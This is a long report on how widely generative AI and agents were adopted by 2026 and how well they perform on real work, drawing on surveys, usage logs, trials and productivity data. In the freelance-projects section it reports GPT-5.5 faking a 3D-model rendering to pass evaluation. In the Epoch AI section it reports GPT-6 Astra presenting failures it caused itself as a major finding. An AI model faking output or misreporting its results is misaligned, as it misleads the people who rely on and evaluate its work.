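About 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, includes both chatbots and agents. The numbers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

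The surveys ask people with jobs whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it outside work. They ask everyone else whether they use it at all. Anyone who answers yes to any of these questions counts as a user, as explained in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a page from FRED, the Federal Reserve's data service. Someone who asks for a recipe once a month therefore counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

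The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks surveys of AI use, reports that nearly 90% of AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. This means about 55% of working-age adults use AI weekly and 16% use it daily.

### Different surveys, different users

Other American surveys give different results. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 adults for Epoch AI. SSRS, a research firm that sells regular data on AI use, published *AI Usage in America* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked specifically about chatbots. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* reports on a Census Bureau household survey.

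| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | Any use, at work or elsewhere (ages 18 to 64) | 62% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | An AI platform in the past week | 65% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | An AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | Published June 2026 | Any use of chatbots | About half |
| Census Bureau, via USAFacts | June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |

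SSRS and Ipsos both asked about the past week, but their results differ by 15 points. Growth in AI use can't explain much of the gap, because the surveys were two months apart and use measured by the Real-Time Population Survey has risen by less than a point a month. Respondents may differ on what counts as an "AI platform". Someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results might or might not report using Google's Gemini.

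Small changes in a question can also create false trends. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a new monthly poll, begun in October, with questions about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect the answers. The poll also lists a made-up AI service to catch people who tick boxes at random, and nobody chose it in October.

The surveys also differ on daily use. Pew found fewer users overall than Stanford, but it found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly. Stanford's figures imply that only 16% of adults are daily users. We can be fairly confident that at least half of American adults use AI, but much less confident about how many use it daily.

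### Faster than the PC and the internet?

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, says that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to a footnote, this figure covers only Americans aged 18 to 64 and comes from the same survey as the 62%, averaged over a year. Elsewhere the report ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28.3% of its population using AI. That estimate comes from Microsoft and is just over half the survey figure.

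The comparison with older technologies uses the same age group and counts from the product or event that opened each mass market: the IBM PC in 1981, commercial traffic on the internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. Bick, Blandin and Deming calculate that about 20% of working-age Americans used a computer three years after the IBM PC's release, and about 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two.

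AI spread faster than the PC and the internet, but it was also easier to start using. An IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, and a household that wanted the internet needed a computer and a connection. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had both. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly people try a free product than of how quickly they reorganise their lives around it.

Growth has also slowed. Adoption of generative AI among working-age Americans reached 45% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, without the slow start of a standard S-curve, but rose only 17 percentage points in the next 21 months.

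### Many workers, few tasks

Use at work is lower. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, 50% used AI at work and 13% did so daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). A third survey in Stanford's monitor shows a recent fall, so it is less certain that use at work is still rising.

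To find out how deeply people use AI, Bick and colleagues showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they performed. Workers who used AI then marked the tasks it regularly helped them with.

In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest share of AI users, at 61%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, colleagues use it for different parts of the job. It is hard for a firm to redesign a process around AI if only some of its staff use AI for that process.

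Experience with generative AI seems to matter more than age, education or sex in how much workers use it. Workers who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. People may gradually learn where it helps, in which case use will deepen even without better models. But the keenest people probably also started earliest, which would produce the same pattern.

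Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. In most cases, though, AI helped with only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% had it do most or all of it.

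### Why one survey finds 18% of firms and another 88%

Estimates for firms differ even more than those for people. The official US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which gets about 20,000 responses in each two-week round. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The question now covers "any business function" (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

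Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the last year before the survey question was reworded, reaching just under 10% in September 2025. By December it was about 18%, and most of this rise must come from the new wording. In manufacturing, the change added 7.5 points to a rate of about 5%, since the old wording could miss factories that use AI for tasks like writing emails but not for production.

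Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compares this survey with one the Atlanta Fed ran with senior leaders of American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses an extra set of Census questions, asked between November 2025 and January 2026, and weights the results by employment. Stanford HAI's headline figure for organisations, 88%, comes from the consultancy McKinsey.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
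|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same firms | The same | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Senior leaders | Language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Senior leaders | Any AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | People in organisations worldwide | AI in at least one function | 88% of respondents |

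Weighting matters because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. If 17% of these small firms and 37% of larger ones use AI, then 18% of all firms use it, and those firms employ about 32% of workers. These figures match the two Census results, so a fairly modest difference in AI use between small and larger firms is enough to explain the gap between them.

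Weighting doesn't explain the remaining gap between 32% and 78%. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think only substantial use counts, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. About one in ten Census respondents didn't know whether their firm used it. McKinsey's sample of roughly 2,000 people over-represents large companies, and McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if a single department does.

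The Census figure is the best estimate of the share of firms that use AI, and the survey of workers is the best guide to how many people use it in their jobs. Both numbers are growing steadily. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports that over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms expected their use of AI to grow much faster than it did.

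*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Executives in seven countries told researchers between May and July 2026 that they expect little further spread. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only 4% of firms, on net, expect to start using AI over the next three years.

### How many firms use agents?

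Estimates of agent use vary for all these reasons, and because people disagree about what an agent is. McKinsey asked about each business function separately and offered answers ranging from no use to "fully scaled". In almost every function, fewer than 10% of respondents reported agents at scale, and about two thirds or more reported no agents at all. Use was higher at technology companies, 24% of which reported using agents at scale in software engineering.

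We can't add these results up to get the share of firms with agents, because the same firm may use them in several functions. Suppose 5% of firms use agents at scale in each of 11 functions. The share that does so in at least one function could be anywhere from 5%, if the same firms use them in every function, to 55%, if no firm uses them in more than one. A survey about "at least one function" will therefore usually give a higher figure than a survey about a particular one.

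Other commercial surveys measure adoption differently. The consultancy Deloitte reported that 15% had orchestrated agents (several agents coordinated on shared work) at scale. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that 89% used agents but only 20% would let them act. Agents differ from chatbots in that they can act, so many of the 89% may be using chatbots and calling them agents.

The Census Bureau's regular survey question covers every kind of AI, including agents, so by its measure no more than about a fifth of American firms were using agents in spring 2026. Most of that fifth probably weren't, since even firms that use AI do little with it.

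### What company records add

AI companies can see how customers use their products. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already joined by June 2025.

If output was 1 unit in June 2025, it was 7 units in March 2026, 4 of them from existing customers. Those customers therefore accounted for 3 of the 6 additional units, or half the growth. A survey that only asks whether a firm uses AI would miss that half, since these firms were users throughout. Longer answers alone would also raise measured output, though.

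Chatterji and colleagues also found that public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research than those without it. But their records cover only one vendor, so some of the companies they count as non-adopters may be using Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic's records show that Claude use is concentrated in some countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use was also concentrated by task. Computing and mathematics made up 36% of conversations, and programming made up over half of conversations in India.

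Companies that built Claude into their own software were more likely than users of the Claude app to hand over whole tasks. About 77% of the companies' use was this kind of automation, compared with about half in the app. Stanford HAI reports that automation in the app rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used public files instead of private logs. Many people write and share "skills" on GitHub, a site for storing code. A skill is a file of instructions that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Lee and colleagues measured how closely the descriptions of about 888,000 skills matched the tasks of 748 occupations.

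Better-paid occupations had closer matches among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but weaker matches among those that require a master's degree or more. Highly paid experts may do work that is hard to write down in advance, or may be able to choose not to automate it. These files record what technically skilled people have chosen to publish, so they are better evidence of which tasks people try to delegate than of how many people in each occupation do so.

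### From chatting to delegating

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of chatbot and agent use, using data on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The figures below cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026 and include only people who had used at least one of the two products.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
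| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ because agents write far more than chatbots. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produces about 27% of the text the average engineer gets from ChatGPT and Codex, but 88% of the text the whole group gets. For example, if seven engineers use only ChatGPT and get one page each, while three use only Codex and get 18 pages each, the average engineer's Codex share is 30%, but Codex writes 54 of the 61 pages, or 89%. A company could truthfully report either figure, but the larger one would make agents seem much more widespread than they are.

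All three groups could use OpenAI's models, so the models' ability alone can't explain the large differences in use. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use, know the models well and share tips with each other, but its lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026. Codex produced about 20% of their AI-generated text by early April and about 75% within another month, while OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging every team to adopt it. At other firms, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal worker's text. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents. Its experience still shows that adoption can be abrupt once an employer removes most of the obstacles.

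People also started giving Codex bigger tasks. OpenAI had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The estimates measure the size of the tasks people requested, not whether Codex succeeded at them.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

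Most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026.

That rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If ability had been the main limit, the length of these runs should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that people were letting its models do less than they could handle. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, although that refers to how long the tasks take humans. After mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled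 and new users gave Claude Code smaller tasks.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving every action.

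Interruptions are only a small share of the corrections people make, so an agent that works uninterrupted for ten minutes may still have done the wrong thing. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real sessions between programmers and coding agents, found that users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to classify them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. Anthropic left out work that runs without a person present, which is a substantial share, so the results describe supervised agents and probably understate how independently agents work overall.

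Running several agents at once is still rare outside AI companies. In one week of June, about two thirds of Codex users with business accounts never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, almost 29% of users ran five or more at once that week.

### Chatbots and agents at the same age

Personal agents have had a slower start than ChatGPT. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's agent, Muse, in its first six weeks. That is about 3% of adults in the two countries. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users worldwide in two months, ten times as many. The figures cover different regions, and some people who set up Muse may not use it, but a tenfold gap is large given that Meta's apps already reach billions of people.

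Codex also lags behind ChatGPT at a similar age. By June 2026, Codex had been available in some form for 14 months, and fewer than 1% of OpenAI's personal users had used it in the past four weeks. Pew found that roughly one American adult in six had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, less than a year after its launch. The measures again differ, since Pew counted anyone who had ever used ChatGPT. But Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, doubling about every two months.

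Agents have started more slowly than chatbots partly because they can spend the user's money, whereas a bad answer from a chatbot does little harm. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every purchase. That leaves about one in five who might let an agent buy things unsupervised.

### What holds firms back, and why software came first

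When the Census Bureau first asked firms why they didn't use AI, most said it didn't apply to their business. Firms that do see a use for it face other obstacles. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) sorts the barriers to handing work to agents into four kinds: physical work, legal accountability, the need for personal trust, and access to data and systems.

Two language models rated almost 19,000 job tasks by how much of each an agent could do, and a sample of their ratings was checked against a person's. Weighted by global employment, 35.2% of working time went to tasks that agents could do at least partly, but only 2.5% to tasks they could do completely. The share they could do at least partly was 48.7% in rich countries and 22.5% in poor ones, where more people do physical work. These are estimates of what is technically possible, so actual use should be lower.

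Accountability and privacy help explain why AI use is surprisingly low in some jobs. A common prediction, based on job tasks, is that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but Bick and colleagues found that only 16.8% did. Medical secretaries work with patients' records, and mistakes can be serious. In contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share, perhaps because nobody stops them from trying it for planning and messages.

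Poor access to data may be the most expensive obstacle to remove. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks require a lot of background information, which in many firms is spread across old systems or exists only in people's heads, so an agent can't, for example, apply a discount policy that only the sales manager knows. Firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise work before agents can do these tasks, and the need for similar complementary investment delayed the gains from electricity. The price of AI seems less important, since the tasks businesses automated most often through Anthropic's models tended to be ones that cost more to run.

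Programmers face few of these obstacles. Their work is already digital, and much of the information an agent needs is in the same folder as the code. They can run tests and undo bad changes. They also built the tools, so they could fix the problems they ran into. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

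Agents have since begun to spread from programming to related work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. The number of non-developers using Codex is also growing faster than the number of developers. Anthropic's logs can't show whether anyone used the resulting documents.

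## Trials on real work: what benchmark ability is worth in practice

To find out whether an agent's work is useful, researchers have to compare it with what people produce without AI, or show it to someone who would have to rely on it. Both methods are slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Only a few good trials exist, and most tested models that companies have since replaced.

### Programmers with and without AI

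METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

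Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards still thought it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown was measured with old tools and among people who knew their code extremely well, so it is weak evidence about programmers in late 2026. The programmers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed remains more relevant, and is a reason to doubt the productivity gains that AI companies' staff report.

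METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and explained why they are hard to trust (METR, 2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
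| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no effect. METR still thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had started to drop out of the study. More programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

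One programmer in METR's trial admitted leaving out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose he has one such task and nine others that each take 5 hours with or without AI. AI cuts his total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If he leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

Agents also make time harder to measure. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long either task had taken. Some said the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI, so times alone can't capture the whole effect. One finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

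METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or a return to set tasks that people can't choose. It has also looked at logs of agents at work, and its *Notes* describe an attempt to use 5,305 Claude Code transcripts to put an upper limit on how much its own technical staff gained from AI. Logs avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they don't record what those people would have done without it.

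### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A trial that times programmers measures the combined work of a person and an AI. Another approach is to ask an expert whether work that an agent did alone is good enough. METR did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and automatic tests determine whether it passes.

Maintainers, the people who look after a project, have to keep working with the code after it passes the tests. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project) without knowing who or what had written it.

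Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for their strictness with human work. Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the problem, faults the tests had missed.

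The maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. If this were true in general, benchmarks would be overstating progress as well as ability. But METR considers this evidence weak, and among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. Many of the complaints about style also look easy to fix with better instructions. The agents may therefore have been capable of acceptable work, but the trial shows that a test score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided.

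### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same project.

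Human judges are expensive, but AI judges tend to miss the same things as the AI workers. In one example from The Decoder, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch the fake.

Of the results below, the first four after the launch score come from the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic published the last two in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

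| Model | Released | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | By October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The success rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five in just over a year. Most of the table is compatible with fairly steady progress in underlying ability, because percentages usually rise slowly near zero and fastest around the middle of the scale. A logistic curve, which has this shape, drawn through the first and last rows passes through about 15% in June, almost exactly where Fable 5 was, and 28% in early September, somewhat above Astra. Fable 5.2, however, was well ahead of its rivals.

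Part of the rise came from the scaffold rather than the models. By the middle of 2026, the testers were giving agents access to over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. They had also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. An employer can do all this too, so the higher scores are a fair guide to what agents can do with a good set-up.

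### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Much office work is less self-contained than a freelance project, which starts with a brief and ends with a file. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested agents on three tasks from his own job that he expected to be difficult. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it alone. Every attempt failed, though he expected AI to manage such tasks by the end of the decade.

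Epoch AI then ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

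The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but still put too much information into a chart.

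In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two newer ones, which had the highest scores on the ECI. Still, none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2's 41% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the tests differ a lot. A freelance client wants one good product, while Epoch AI's tasks include planning research and interpreting the results. Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample.

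Other tests of long office projects show similar results. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from simulated projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder. A model can score this low while still meeting most requirements. For example, if a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 about 3% of the time.

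*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result is early and based on only one target paper, but it suggests that agents can do much of the work in a research project long before they can do all of it.

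### When checking costs more than doing the work

Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people elsewhere to hand over each task in the same way once AI reaches the human standard. This helps explain why a small gain in a model's score can abruptly change how someone works.

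Suppose a task takes *d* minutes to do yourself. If you give it to an agent, you spend *c* minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, another *r* minutes repairing it. When the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is

c + (1 − p) × r

Delegating saves time only if this is less than *d*, which means

p > 1 − (d − c) / r

If checking an agent's work on a one-hour task takes 30 minutes and repairing a failed attempt takes 80 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 62.5% of the time to be worth using. Repair takes longer than the task itself because you first have to understand what the agent did and perhaps start again.

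You could also skip the check, but then mistakes reach other people. If each mistake takes ten hours to fix, skipping the check becomes the better choice once the agent succeeds about 94% of the time.

| Success rate | Average minutes with checking | Average minutes without checking | Best choice | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 300 | Do it yourself | 0 |
| 60% | 62 | 240 | Do it yourself | 0 |
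| 70% | 54 | 180 | Delegate and check | 6 |
| 80% | 46 | 120 | Delegate and check | 14 |
| 90% | 38 | 60 | Delegate and check | 22 |
| 95% | 34 | 30 | Delegate without checking | 30 |
| 99% | 31 | 6 | Delegate without checking | 54 |

An improvement from 50% to 60% doesn't help this user. The next ten points change what they do all day, even though they save only six minutes per task at first. The last four points save the most time, 24 minutes, although a benchmark chart would show steady progress throughout.

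The threshold depends on the job as much as on the model. Someone who knows a project very well can do many tasks quickly, so *d* is small and there is little time to save. This may be one reason the programmers in METR's first trial were slower with AI. An agent's draft can also be useful even if it always needs work. If checking the draft takes 15 minutes and repairing it takes 30, delegating takes 45 minutes, which is still less than the hour the task would take without the agent.

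An agent that fails most of the time can still save human work if its output is quick to check. For example, a client might need one hour to judge a design project that takes a designer ten hours. If an agent succeeds 41% of the time and a designer starts afresh whenever it fails, the project takes an average of 1 + 0.59 × 10 = 6.9 hours of human work instead of ten.

Work from better models can take longer to check, though. The Decoder reports that weaker models in AA-Briefcase missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details spread across several documents. In the one-hour example, suppose a new model raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, but its mistakes are harder to find, so checking takes 50 minutes instead of 30. The average time rises from 54 minutes to 62, which is longer than the user would take alone.

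These thresholds differ between people, firms and tasks, so total use across the economy can still rise smoothly.

### Has AI sped up discovery?

Larger-scale effects should be easiest to see in fields where successes can be counted individually and someone records them. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR collected such records for software security, mathematics and algorithms up to August 2026 and looked for changes in the slope of their trends. The records include discoveries made with AI's help and discoveries AI made alone.

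Security showed by far the clearest change. The table gives the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in four sets of software. The fourth column adjusts for the unfinished year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers files) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
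| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Few of the Microsoft and Firefox reports credit AI, so we can't tell from them alone how much of the rise it caused. People who find flaws with AI may not mention it, and fear of AI may also have led companies to spend more on ordinary security work. In some projects a larger share of the new flaws are minor, but in cURL the share rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36.

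Attackers' use of these flaws has grown much less than the number disclosed. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR cites, counted 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so this gap may close. Epoch AI detected no rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

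In mathematics, results are harder to count than papers. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main server for preprints (papers posted before peer review) nearly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper in preprints across many fields, and found that mathematicians' theorems contained as many errors as before. The total number of results could still have risen because there were more papers, but counting papers or results doesn't measure how much the results matter.

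METR therefore also counted solutions to problems from well-known lists. By August, mathematicians had used AI to solve two of these problems and half of a third. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and a simple calculation supports that assessment. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from a list of 100 by Ben Green. They then solved three more in about eight months, counting the half-solved problem and one solution that did not credit AI. At the old rate, that would happen by chance roughly one time in eight.

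On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis was on three of METR's lists, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. One result can't establish a rate, but this one makes it much harder to argue that AI is solving only problems nobody had seriously attempted.

METR followed seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the chess engine Stockfish, and surprisingly found no clear acceleration in any of them by August. Agents had made five of the contributions to the speedrun. An AI system had also cut the record for training a small image classifier by 23%, from 2.59 seconds, but earlier records had fallen by similar amounts. Stockfish kept improving at about 50 rating points a year, and the only change in which a language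 model was credited made it 0.6% faster.

METR found this puzzling, because a computer can check a faster program automatically, and researchers had reported AI breakthroughs on such problems. METR suggested that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, or that some problems suit AI better than others. AI companies may also be keeping better algorithms secret, particularly those for training models. If so, the public record would miss the discoveries that matter most for AI's effect on its own progress.

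### Productivity statistics

National productivity figures cover every kind of work, including work that nobody can turn into a test. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign that productivity has surged as the models have improved.

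These figures could easily hide a real gain, though. About 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs. If it let each of them produce 4% more per hour, and they were otherwise typical workers, total output per hour would be 1.8% higher. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the four years since ChatGPT's launch. Statisticians corrected the job count for March 2025 by almost 900,000, or about 0.6% of American employment, so a single revision can be larger than a year of such gains.

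The figures make it unlikely that AI has had a very large effect so far. If it had already made those workers 40% more productive, output per hour would be 18% higher. That would have added more than 4 percentage points a year to growth from other causes, which would be easy to see in the figures. We can't tell from them whether AI caused a smaller rise, because productivity also changes with investment, the business cycle and the mix of industries.

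Output statistics also leave out some of what agents do. If a programmer uses an agent to finish early and goes home without telling anyone, the firm reports the same output and the same hours. Fixing a security flaw before anyone exploits it adds nothing to measured output, however much damage the fix prevents.

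## Forecasts from trends and models: when agents will reach a threshold

A forecast of what agents will be able to do is useful only if people can later agree whether it came true. The forecast "Agents will do the work of a researcher by 2028" doesn't specify which work, how well or how often. A capability threshold is a level of ability that somebody names in advance as important. The forecast date can move by years depending on how they define that level.

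### What counts as a threshold

The simplest way to define a threshold is by task length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether firms will build software instead of buying it, uses time horizons equal to a skilled person's working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours).

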